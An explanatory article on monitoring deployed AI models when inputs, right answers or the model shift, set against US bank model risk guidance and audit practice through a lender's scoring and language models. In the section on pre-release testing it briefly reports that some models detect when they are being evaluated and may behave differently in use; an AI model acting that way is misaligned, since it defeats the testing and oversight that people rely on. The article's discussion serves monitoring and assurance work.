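# Monitoring AI models after deployment when their inputs and outputs shift: bank model risk management and audit certificates

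## What can change once an AI model is in use?

Monitoring after deployment is the repeated measurement of an AI model while people rely on it. Organisations usually test a model before release, but a model that passes can behave differently months later because its users, the world or the model itself has changed. Banks have long faced this problem with the statistical models they use for lending. They use the term "model risk" for the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Monitoring is a newer practice for AI systems in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, drew on three workshops and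 87 papers and found that the field had not settled on validated methods or a common terminology.

A lender might use two systems. The first is a credit-scoring model that the lender built itself. It uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The second is a language model, bought from a supplier, that reads the application file and drafts a loan assessment for a loan officer. The supplier trains the language model and runs it on its own servers, while the lender, as deployer, sends files and receives text.

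### Inputs, right answers and the model

At time t, each system has an input distribution P_t(x), which gives how often each kind of case x arrives; a relation P_t(y|x), which gives the probability that y is the right answer for case x; and a model f_t, which turns inputs into outputs. For the scoring model, the right answer is whether the borrower defaulted, which becomes known later. For the language model, it is an assessment that a competent credit officer applying the lender's current policy would accept, and officers may disagree. In both cases, x is the applicant's file. The model f_t also includes anything the lender or supplier adds, such as instructions, settings or a search tool that fetches passages from the policy manual.

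Input shift is a change in the distribution of cases a model receives, so that P_t(x) ≠ P_u(x) for two times t and u. A large shift occurred in US credit reports in 2025, when a pause on reporting delinquent federal student loans ended. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded delinquency rate on student loans rose from below 1% to nearly 8%. A scoring model that uses credit reports therefore received many more bad records within a few months. Whether that looks abnormal depends on the reference period, the stretch of past data against which a monitor compares current data. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that just over 10% of student loan balances were past due by early 2026, close to the level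 before the pandemic. That rate is a jump if the reference period is the pause years, but nearly normal if it is 2019.

The lender's language model would undergo input shift if the lender began offering loans to the self-employed, who upload bookkeeping exports where salaried applicants upload payslips. Prompts to general chatbots do shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts from 2023 and 2024 by date, user group and region, and found differences across all three. They then trained small models on one group of prompts and tested each on prompts from another group, comparing it with the same kind of model trained on that second group. The model trained on the first group lost 73% of the comparisons on average, as graded by a judge model (an AI model that grades other models' outputs). This does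 not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, and the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, making them far smaller than those that leading suppliers sell.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input: P_t(y|x) ≠ P_u(y|x). Rising unemployment can make an applicant with unchanged income, debts and payment history more likely to default. For the language model, suppose the lender lowers its limit on debt payments from 45% to 40% of income. The right answer for the same file at 42% changes from "acceptable" in February to "refer to a senior officer" in March.

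Model change means that the system itself changes (f_t ≠ f_u). The scoring model changes when the lender retrains it on newer loans. At one large Kenyan bank described in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), staff each month updated the models that score borrowers on their behaviour. The language model can change without any action by the lender. Suppliers can alter weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, routing between models or numerical precision while the model name that customers call stays the same (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026). For example, the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

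The literature uses these words loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y|x), which takes in input shift as well. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) separates out "prior probability shift", in which the share of each right answer changes while the cases behind each answer look as they did before. In lending this would mean more defaulters of the familiar sort. Bayes' rule shows where such a change ends up:

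P_t(y|x) = P(x|y) · P_t(y) / P_t(x)

If P_t(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, then in general both P_t(x) and P_t(y|x) change. When more borrowers default, more files look like defaulters' files, and any given file carries a higher risk of default. Real changes are often mixed in this way. The student loan episode is an example, because a clean record during the reporting pause was weak evidence of good payment, and a clean record afterwards was stronger evidence.

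### Why an output alarm does not name the cause

Write f_t(o|x) for the probability that the model returns output o for input x. The share of output o among everything the system produces is then

Q_t(o) = Σ_x P_t(x) · f_t(o|x)

Changes in the inputs or the model affect the outputs directly. The relation P_t(y|x) does not appear in this sum, so concept shift, a change in this relation, affects the outputs only indirectly. This happens either because the inputs reflect the shift, as recent missed payments can, or because someone retrains the model on newer outcomes.

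The same change in a model's average prediction can have different causes. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants are salaried and the scoring model gives them a 2% chance of default, while 20% are self-employed and get 8%. The average prediction is 3.2%. If it rises to 4.4% one month, the share of self-employed applicants may have doubled to 40%, which is input shift. Or the mix may be unchanged, and a retrained model now gives the self-employed 14%. That retraining could be a mistake, or it could be the correct response to concept shift, if 14% of self-employed borrowers now do default. If the lender had kept the old model through that concept shift, the average prediction would have stayed at 3.2% while actual defaults rose to 4.4%, and a monitor that tracked only outputs would have missed the change.

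Figures on whether borrowers later defaulted can mislead too. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) compares US mortgages from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks tightened their rules and turned risky applicants away. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, even though the poor economy had made any given borrower in that group riskier. For the better-qualified applicants of 2010, the 2006 model predicted 2.4%, which was too low by a modest 13% or so of the observed rate. The change in applicants (input shift) had hidden the rise in risk for a given borrower (concept shift).

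A more sophisticated single metric does not solve this either. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates this with two standard measures of a scoring model. AUROC measures how well a model ranks borrowers who default above those who repay. It may barely change when everyone's risk rises together, even though every predicted probability is then too low. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, does change in that case, but it also changes when defaults merely become more or less common.

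A change in the language model's output is also ambiguous, and someone has to investigate to find the cause. If its drafts become shorter and vaguer, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests that the supplier may have updated the model without notice, the inputs may have changed, or the prompts may have grown so long that quality suffers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds changes in the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy as possible causes.

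### Random variation is not drift

A process is stationary if its distribution stays the same over time and non-stationary otherwise. The language model can give different answers to the same file because it draws each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, but it is still stationary if that distribution stays the same all year. The scoring model always gives the same file the same score within a month, but it is non-stationary if the lender retrains it every month.

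Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, ran an experiment close to the lender's case. Their prompt described a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, and included the classification rules. Debt payments were 40% of income, so the right answer under the rules was "Medium" risk. They asked for the classification in five wordings, 100 times each at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Some runs returned "High", and how many did so depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the ratio did not eliminate the error and sometimes made it worse.

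When the wording of the lender's instructions stays the same, differences between answers are random variation. Changing the wording is a model change, because the instructions are part of f_t. Under one wording, the model sometimes answered "High" first and corrected itself to "Medium" further down, so the error rate depended on whether the researchers scored the first line or the whole reply. The experiment covered only one model and one imaginary borrower, so it can't show how often language models misclassify borrowers in general.

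A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently in a different order. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, but a supplier could still replace the model with a new version that answers differently.

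A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of requests on which two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a person. A positive count is a reason to inspect those requests, but not necessarily a failure, since the update may have improved the outcomes. If the model samples its answers, the count also needs a baseline, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. For example, if it rates a borrower "Medium" with probability 0.9 and "High" with probability 0.1, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino instead compare the distributions of answers from different dates. This comparison must also allow for chance. A fall from 90 "Medium" ratings in 100 to 86 is within normal random variation,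 but a fall to 60 is not.

### Where the changes come from

The most obvious changes come from retraining and supplier updates. The conditions in which a model is used can also change, at different speeds. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives examples from lending: a new regulation takes effect suddenly, credit habits change gradually, seasonal patterns recur, and economic cycles take years. Recurring changes should be treated separately, because a monitor that compares December with November will find a shift every year.

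Staff can start using a model for a new purpose without anyone deciding to allow it. Loan officers who like the drafting tool may start using it for rejection letters, which nobody tested it for. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, but a bank can only do that analysis if it knows about the new use.

Edits to prompts and retrieved documents are easy to overlook because they feel like office work. For example, if the lender adopts the new 40% limit on debt payments on 1 March but doesn't replace the policy manual in the search tool until 15 March, the language model drafts assessments under the old rule for two weeks. Those drafts don't look unusual, and the visible jump comes on 15 March, when the system becomes correct again.

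The last cause is the model's own effect on the world. The Kenyan lenders in *Risk, Data, Alignment* found that customers learned which behaviour raised their credit limit. Customers who knew that busy accounts earned more credit could move money around to look busy, so a lender added other variables to the model. In the notation, customers changed P_t(x). Heavy account use became a weaker sign of ability to repay, which changed P_t(y|x), and the lender responded by changing f_t. Lending decisions also limit the evidence, since a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Something similar can happen with the language model if officers get used to its drafts and stop correcting them, and those drafts later serve as examples of good work. Participants in the NIST workshops said there was too little research on such loops between people and AI systems.

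### What a test before release can settle

Let P_t(x) be the share of cases of kind x at time t, and r_t(x) the expected error on those cases. The overall error is R_t = Σ_x P_t(x) · r_t(x), and a test before release estimates R_0. If only the mix of cases changes, the lender can calculate the new overall error from the old test results, provided the test included every kind of case in the new mix. Suppose the test showed that the scoring model misjudges 5% of salaried and 15% of self-employed applicants. At a mix of 80 to 20, the overall error is 7%. If the mix becomes 60 to 40, the overall error rises to 9%, which the lender can work out without a new test. Concept shift and model change alter r_t(x) itself, and the old test data cannot show by how much.

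Test coverage is a severe problem for language models because there are too many ways to phrase a request to try them all. Garcia-Lorite and Merino still defend testing before release as a way to reduce uncertainty about foreseeable behaviour, which seems the right way to judge its value. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) emphasise unforeseen changes, such as users adapting to a system's outputs. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to detect when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once in use.

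Validation is a critical test of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are, normally done before first use and again later. Ongoing monitoring repeatedly checks, during use, that the model still performs as expected. An audit examines whether a system or an organisation meets stated criteria. A bank's internal auditors, for instance, generally judge whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and effectively, rather than repeating the validation. An audit certificate is an assessor's dated statement that the system or organisation met the criteria. All of these are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, given to someone who relies on a system, that a claim about it is true. Usage of these terms varies. Vadlamani and colleagues, for example, use "auditing" for continuous statistical checks on a deployed system, which a bank would call monitoring.

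## How do banks manage the risk that a model is wrong?

The method US banks use dates from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued a letter known as SR 11-7. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is a five-page summary. The detail is in its attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and keeps the main steps but drops much of the detail on how to carry them out.

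Under the 2011 definition, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Its three components are the data and assumptions that go in, the calculation, and the report that puts the estimate in a form managers can use. The lender's scoring model could calculate every probability correctly and still lead to bad loans if the loan officer's screen showed an applicant's score from a previous application.

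A model can be wrong because of poor data, a bad assumption or a coding mistake, according to the Federal Reserve and OCC. A bank can also misuse a sound model by applying it outside the conditions it suits, for example by carrying on as before when its customers change. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners that dates from 2007, describes how a credit score that understates risk leads a bank to approve applicants it would otherwise have refused, build up a large portfolio of riskier loans than it planned for, and lose earnings and capital as borrowers fall behind.

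### From inventory to retirement

The cycle starts with an inventory, a list of every model that the bank is using, is developing or has recently retired. Under the 2011 guidance, each entry should give the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. One person or unit keeps the list for the whole bank, because the bank can see some risks only by looking at several models together. If three models use the same credit reports, a change such as the return of student loan delinquencies in 2025 affects all three.

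The bank then ranks its models by materiality, or how much depends on them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance defines materiality by exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, which a bank can measure, for example, by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally rank higher than others. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which grows with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and the weakness of its data. A simple scorecard that decides most of a bank's consumer loans may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a complex model that picks recipients for marketing emails. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important.

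Development begins with a written statement of what the model is for. Developers check that their data resemble the bank's own customers. They then test the model on cases they held back (an out-of-sample test), on extreme values to find where it stops working, and on cases from a later period (an out-of-time test). The out-of-time test is the closest thing to a drift test before release, but it can only reveal changes that have already happened. For example, a model built on loans from 2022 and 2023 has to predict what happened to loans from 2024.

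People who did not build the model then validate it. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Approval therefore often comes with limits, such as a maximum loan size. Under both the 2011 and 2026 guidance, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it tells users so and adds other controls. The 2011 guidance describes this for cases where data are missing, while the 2026 guidance gives an urgent business need as its example.

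Monitoring starts on the first day of use. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year, although this review could just confirm that the earlier validation still held. A material change to the model requires new validation work. When results keep falling outside limits the bank set in advance, the bank adjusts the model, recalibrates it (corrects its probabilities without changing its structure) or replaces it.

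### The three parts of validation

Validation has the same three parts in both texts: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, and ongoing monitoring. The last two continue after release.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine whether the model's design suits its purpose. They review the choice of variables, the assumptions and the data, and run their own tests rather than relying only on the developers' evidence. For the scoring model, they might ask why it treats a short credit history as a sign of risk, and whether that holds for recent immigrants. According to the 2026 guidance, theory is a poor guide to some models. Validators can assess these by measuring which inputs drive the output, or by comparing the model with others.

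Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its main form is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build the model. The outcomes cover the same length of time as the forecast, so testing a model that predicts default within twelve months requires twelve months of repayment data for each loan.

The result of monitoring depends on what the bank measures. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance that the agency withdrew in April 2026, gives an example. When the model was developed, 60 borrowers with a score of 200 repaid for each one who defaulted. Later only 30 did, and the odds at other scores fell similarly. The default rate at that score had roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the model still ranked borrowers correctly. The OCC regarded such a model as a valid predictor of relative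 risk, even though the bank's losses would rise. If the odds at different scores also moved closer together, the model would be getting worse at ranking borrowers. The OCC let the bank decide whether to replace the model, and the bank had to weigh the losses from more bad loans against the cost of a new scorecard.

Back-testing is slow because, according to the OCC, the quality of a new borrower may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. The OCC therefore distinguished front-end reports, which compare today's applicants and scores with those in the development data, from back-end reports on late payments and defaults. It also recommended logging events that affect lending, such as a new marketing campaign, so that analysts could later tell a change in the bank's strategy from a failure of the model. The 2011 guidance also called for "early warning" measures that start soon after release,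 to complement back-testing over the full period.

Ongoing monitoring is the part that deals most directly with change, and the 2011 guidance describes four tools for it.

In process verification, staff check that every component works as designed. They confirm that incoming data are accurate and complete, that only approved people can change the code, and that the system logs each change. This would catch a payroll feed that starts sending monthly income in a field meant for yearly income.

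In benchmarking, banks compare a model's results with those of an alternative, such as a credit bureau's score. If the two disagree, the bank needs to investigate, but the benchmark may be wrong rather than the model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right if both rely on the same data. During the pause on reporting delinquent student loans, for example, a lender's model and a bureau score could both have rated a borrower too highly.

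Sensitivity checks measure how much a model's output changes when its inputs change slightly. If a 1% rise in income changes an applicant's estimated risk from 3% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Analysts should also vary several inputs at once, since some faults don't appear when inputs are varied one at a time.

Overrides are decisions in which staff set aside the model's result. Under the 1997 guidance, banks should separately track the outcomes of three kinds of override: those that follow a bank policy, those based on information the model lacks, and those based on a "gut feeling". Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides, or a pattern of overrides that improve on the model's results, is often a sign that the model needs revision.

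Process verification and sensitivity checks don't compare the model's outputs with the right answers, so both can miss a concept shift. Benchmarking will miss it too if nobody has updated the benchmark. Overrides may reveal it sooner, because loan officers talk to customers and can notice a change before it shows up in defaults. The officers may also be wrong, so the bank has to check their decisions as well.

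### Who may challenge a model

Tests achieve little if nobody acts on them. The agencies' answer is effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve now gives three conditions for it:

- Expertise: the reviewers understand the model and the business that uses it.
- Independence: they are free enough from the model's developers and users to stay objective.
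- Standing: they have enough influence in the organisation to bring about a change.

The 2011 guidance named incentives, competence and influence instead. The overlap is large, but "incentives" was broader than independence because it also covered pay and promotion, so a bank could reward validators for the quality of their criticism. The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested that a practical sign of influence was a record of cases in which a validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

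Users know the business well, but they are less likely to question an error that benefits them, so banks can't rely on users' complaints alone to find a model's errors. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume will soon notice if a model rejects too many applicants, but may never mention it if the model accepts too many. Developers know the model best, so they may do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person critically reviews their work and adds further checks.

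The 2011 guidance divides the remaining responsibilities. The model's owner, usually the business unit that uses it, is accountable for its use and performance. Developers build and document it. Risk-control staff, who include or oversee the validators, can restrict its use. Internal auditors check whether all of these people do their jobs. They compare the inventory with the models actually in use, check that validations took place on time, and judge whether the validators have the skill and standing to report bad news. An auditor who helped validate a model should not also assess the framework, because they would be judging their own work. The auditors report their findings to the board of directors or someone it appoints.

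### One cycle for the lender's scoring model

Suppose the lender is a bank that uses its scoring model for 10,000 loans a year, averaging $20,000 each. Neither text sets numerical thresholds, so the bank has to choose its own. The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Metric | Threshold | Owner of the step | Consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Models in use but not on the list | 0 | Head of model risk | The bank suspends the unlisted model |
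| Ranking | New lending per year that relies on the model | Below $100 million | Head of model risk | Full validation and monthly monitoring |
| Development test | AUROC on loans from a later year | At least 0.75 | Lead developer | Developers rework the model |
| Validation | Margin of error in each customer group's default rate | At most 2 percentage points | Lead validator | Limits on use, or rejection |
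| Approval with limits | Loans that break a limit | 0 | Head of consumer lending | Automatic approvals stop |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monthly override rate in each customer group | At most 10% | Head of consumer lending | The validator reviews the cases within 30 days |
| Outcomes analysis | Defaults within 12 months on half a year's loans | Inside the 95% range around the forecast | Lead validator | Investigation, then recalibration or a new model |
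| Revalidation | Forecast error of the adjusted model on other loans | Smaller than the old model's, and inside the 95% range | Lead validator | The bank retires the model |

The model is on the list. It supports $200 million of new lending a year, so it ranks as highly material and needs a full validation. Its AUROC in the out-of-time test is 0.78, which passes.

The validator then finds a weakness. The development data include only 300 self-employed borrowers, of whom 24 defaulted. That is a default rate of 8%, with a 95% margin of error of

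1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

The true rate could plausibly be from 4.9% to 11.1%. The bank would need about 700 such borrowers to reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points. It approves the model on the condition that a loan officer reviews any self-employed applicant who asks for more than $20,000.

The model goes live in January. In September, officers override it for 12% of self-employed applicants, mostly to refuse people the model had passed. They tell the validator that several of these applicants had recently lost large contracts. The validator can't confirm that the officers were right, because an applicant who never got a loan leaves no repayment record. As a precaution, the bank lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000.

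By the following June, every loan from the first half-year has had its twelve months. There are 5,000 of them: 4,000 to salaried borrowers, with a predicted default rate of 2%, and 1,000 to self-employed borrowers, with a predicted rate of 8%. The forecast is 80 + 80 = 160 defaults. If defaults are independent of each other, the standard deviation is

√(4,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 12.3,

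and the 95% range runs from 136 to 184. The bank counts 220. Defaults tend to cluster in a recession, so the real range is wider than this and a breach is only a reason to investigate. Here the investigation is informative. Salaried borrowers defaulted 80 times, exactly as forecast, which makes a general downturn an unlikely cause. Self-employed borrowers defaulted 140 times, a rate of 14%. That is well above the 11.1% that the original sample could plausibly support, so the small sample probably doesn't explain it either. The likeliest cause is a concept shift among the self-employed.

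The developers raise the model's estimate for this group to 14%. They fitted that number to the first half-year's loans, so the validator needs other loans to test it. The validator uses the 5,000 loans from the second half-year, which have the same mix of borrowers and complete their twelve months in December. Until then, a loan officer reviews every self-employed applicant. Of the 5,000 loans, 212 default. The old model forecast 160 defaults, and the adjusted model forecast 220, with a 95% range of 192 to 248. The actual number falls within that range, so the adjusted model passes and the bank approves it. If it had failed, the bank would have built a new model and retired this one.

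The approved correction came two years after the model went live. The overrides were a warning sign in the ninth month, and the back-test confirmed the problem in the eighteenth. Loans made in the first six months had 60 more defaults than forecast, which put up to $1.2 million at risk, based on the average loan size.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

The new definition of a model is narrower. A model must now be "complex", and a method that applies only mathematical theory no longer counts. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A footnote excludes generative AI. The lender's scoring model is still covered, but a spreadsheet that checks debt payments against 40% of income probably is not. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy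 paper, suggests that banks may also stop treating some machine-learning tools as models, such as clustering methods that sort customers into groups. These tools can still be wrong, and CRA advises banks to keep monitoring them.

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models. The 2011 letter covered every bank that the Federal Reserve supervised and let small ones take simpler steps. The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and reported that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated the 2011 guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.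 A small bank with one simple scorecard can now spend less on formal validation, and a large one can move staff from trivial models to important ones. CRA found that many practitioners welcomed this.

The drawback is that banks lose practical instruction. Orrick lists what the agencies removed or cut back, including override analysis, process verification of computer code, early-warning measures and the parallel test of an old and an adjusted model. The lender got its first warning from override analysis and used the parallel test to justify its correction. Banks can still use both methods, but a manager who wants to cut the monitoring budget can now point out that the supervisors' text no longer mentions them.

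Under the agencies' 2026 guidance, the quality of validation also depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is only a partial change, since the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence "is not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. The new wording helps a bank whose two best modellers work in the same department and can review each other's work honestly. But it also makes weak reviews easier for a bank to defend, because an examiner can quickly see whether a validator reports to the head of lending, while judging rigour takes time and skill.

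The largest change is that non-compliance with the 2026 guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote keeps the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Four months later, two of the agencies narrowed that power. Under the OCC and FDIC's rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed, or is likely to materially harm, the bank's finances or is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a formal demand for correction, known as a matter requiring attention, only if such harm has occurred or can reasonably be expected, or if the bank has violated banking law. They can raise lesser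 weaknesses as informal observations. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to a law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance. Examiners can still take observations into account when they rate a bank's management.

Critics of the rule told the agencies that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial losses. The OCC and FDIC replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisory experience. The two agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, processes and documentation. For model monitoring, the critics seem to have the better argument, because a missing monitor does no damage until the model goes wrong. If the lender had no monitoring at all, it would probably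 lose about a million dollars every six months, on the figures above. That would hardly count as material harm at a bank with more than $30 billion in assets, so an examiner who found the gap could probably offer only an observation unless the bank had also broken a law.

A bank still has its own reasons to monitor a model that loses it money. Those reasons are weaker when the model wrongly refuses good applicants, because the applicants bear much of the harm and the bank never learns that they would have repaid. The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 guidance refers only to adverse financial consequences. CRA points out that fair-lending failures often lead to legal penalties, which are also financial consequences, and recommends that banks keep counting non-financial harm when they rank their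 models.

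## Do the bank rules cover generative AI and agents?

The US guidance on model risk covers the lender's scoring model but not its language model. Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database or sending a payment. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the rest of the footnote, quoted in the American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the scoring model would stay in scope even if the lender rebuilt it as a neural network.

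The language model might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The OCC's April bulletin defines a model as something that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and a drafted loan assessment is mostly prose. If the lender asked the language model for a probability of default, the answer would be a quantitative estimate, but the footnote would still exclude the model. The bulletin does not define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank that adapts a language model to return only a number between 0 and 1 could probably argue either that the footnote excludes the model or that it does not.

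Many systems combine both kinds of model. For example, a language model might read an applicant's bank statements and extract a monthly income, which the scoring model then uses. The guidance covers the scoring model, and validating that model includes reviewing its data. The validator should therefore compare a sample of the extracted incomes with the statements, although the guidance does not call for validating the language model itself. According to American Banker, auditors already follow such chains from a generative AI tool through a bank's credit models to its reserves against bad loans.

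Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a speech ten days after the guidance came out, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the use of generative and agentic AI, but left open which parts of model risk management should apply to them. The agencies had promised to seek public comment on that question "in the near future" through a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued the request.

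### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework that its examiners may use when they review a bank's AI. Following an executive order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. According to a footnote in the framework, the OCC's April guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI.

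The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Pillar | What it addresses | Example for the lender's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may draft assessments but not rejection letters |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | An officer approves a loan because a draft overstates income |
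| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | An officer approves each draft before anyone uses it |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of consumer lending gets a monthly error report |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Officers write assessments themselves if the supplier's service fails |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Internal auditors check whether officers really review the drafts |

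The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of the framework's recommendations use "may" or "could". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks still have a reason to read the framework because it indicates what examiners are likely to look at.

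Under the framework, a bank may rank its AI uses by their potential consequences, how much agency people have handed over, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The framework covers this agent's risk, but the April guidance excludes the agent because it follows fixed rules.

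How safe the lender's language model is depends on what the officers do with its drafts, even though it looks like the safer system in this example because it only drafts. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and officers change only 1% of drafts. Even if every change corrects a serious error, at least four out of five serious errors get through. The lender has then given the model more agency than its procedures suggest, and it should rank the tool higher even though nothing technical has changed.

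### Model risk, monitoring and challenge in the framework

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the section on model risk management treats some of the banking principles as "instructive" for generative AI and agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its answers to the same input vary (its non-determinism), and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models.

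The model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed about six times a year, so a yearly validation would have tested roughly one version in six. The lender must also repeat each test because the model is non-deterministic. If it misreads a particular file in 10% of runs, a single run will usually not show the error. The lender needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047.

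The wording on reliance on a supplier is harder to interpret. It could justify more frequent checks, because the supplier can change the model without notice, or excuse shallow ones, because the lender cannot inspect the weights or the training data. The agencies are separately revising their guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which Bowman criticised as vague. On 13 November they gave the public more time to comment on the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

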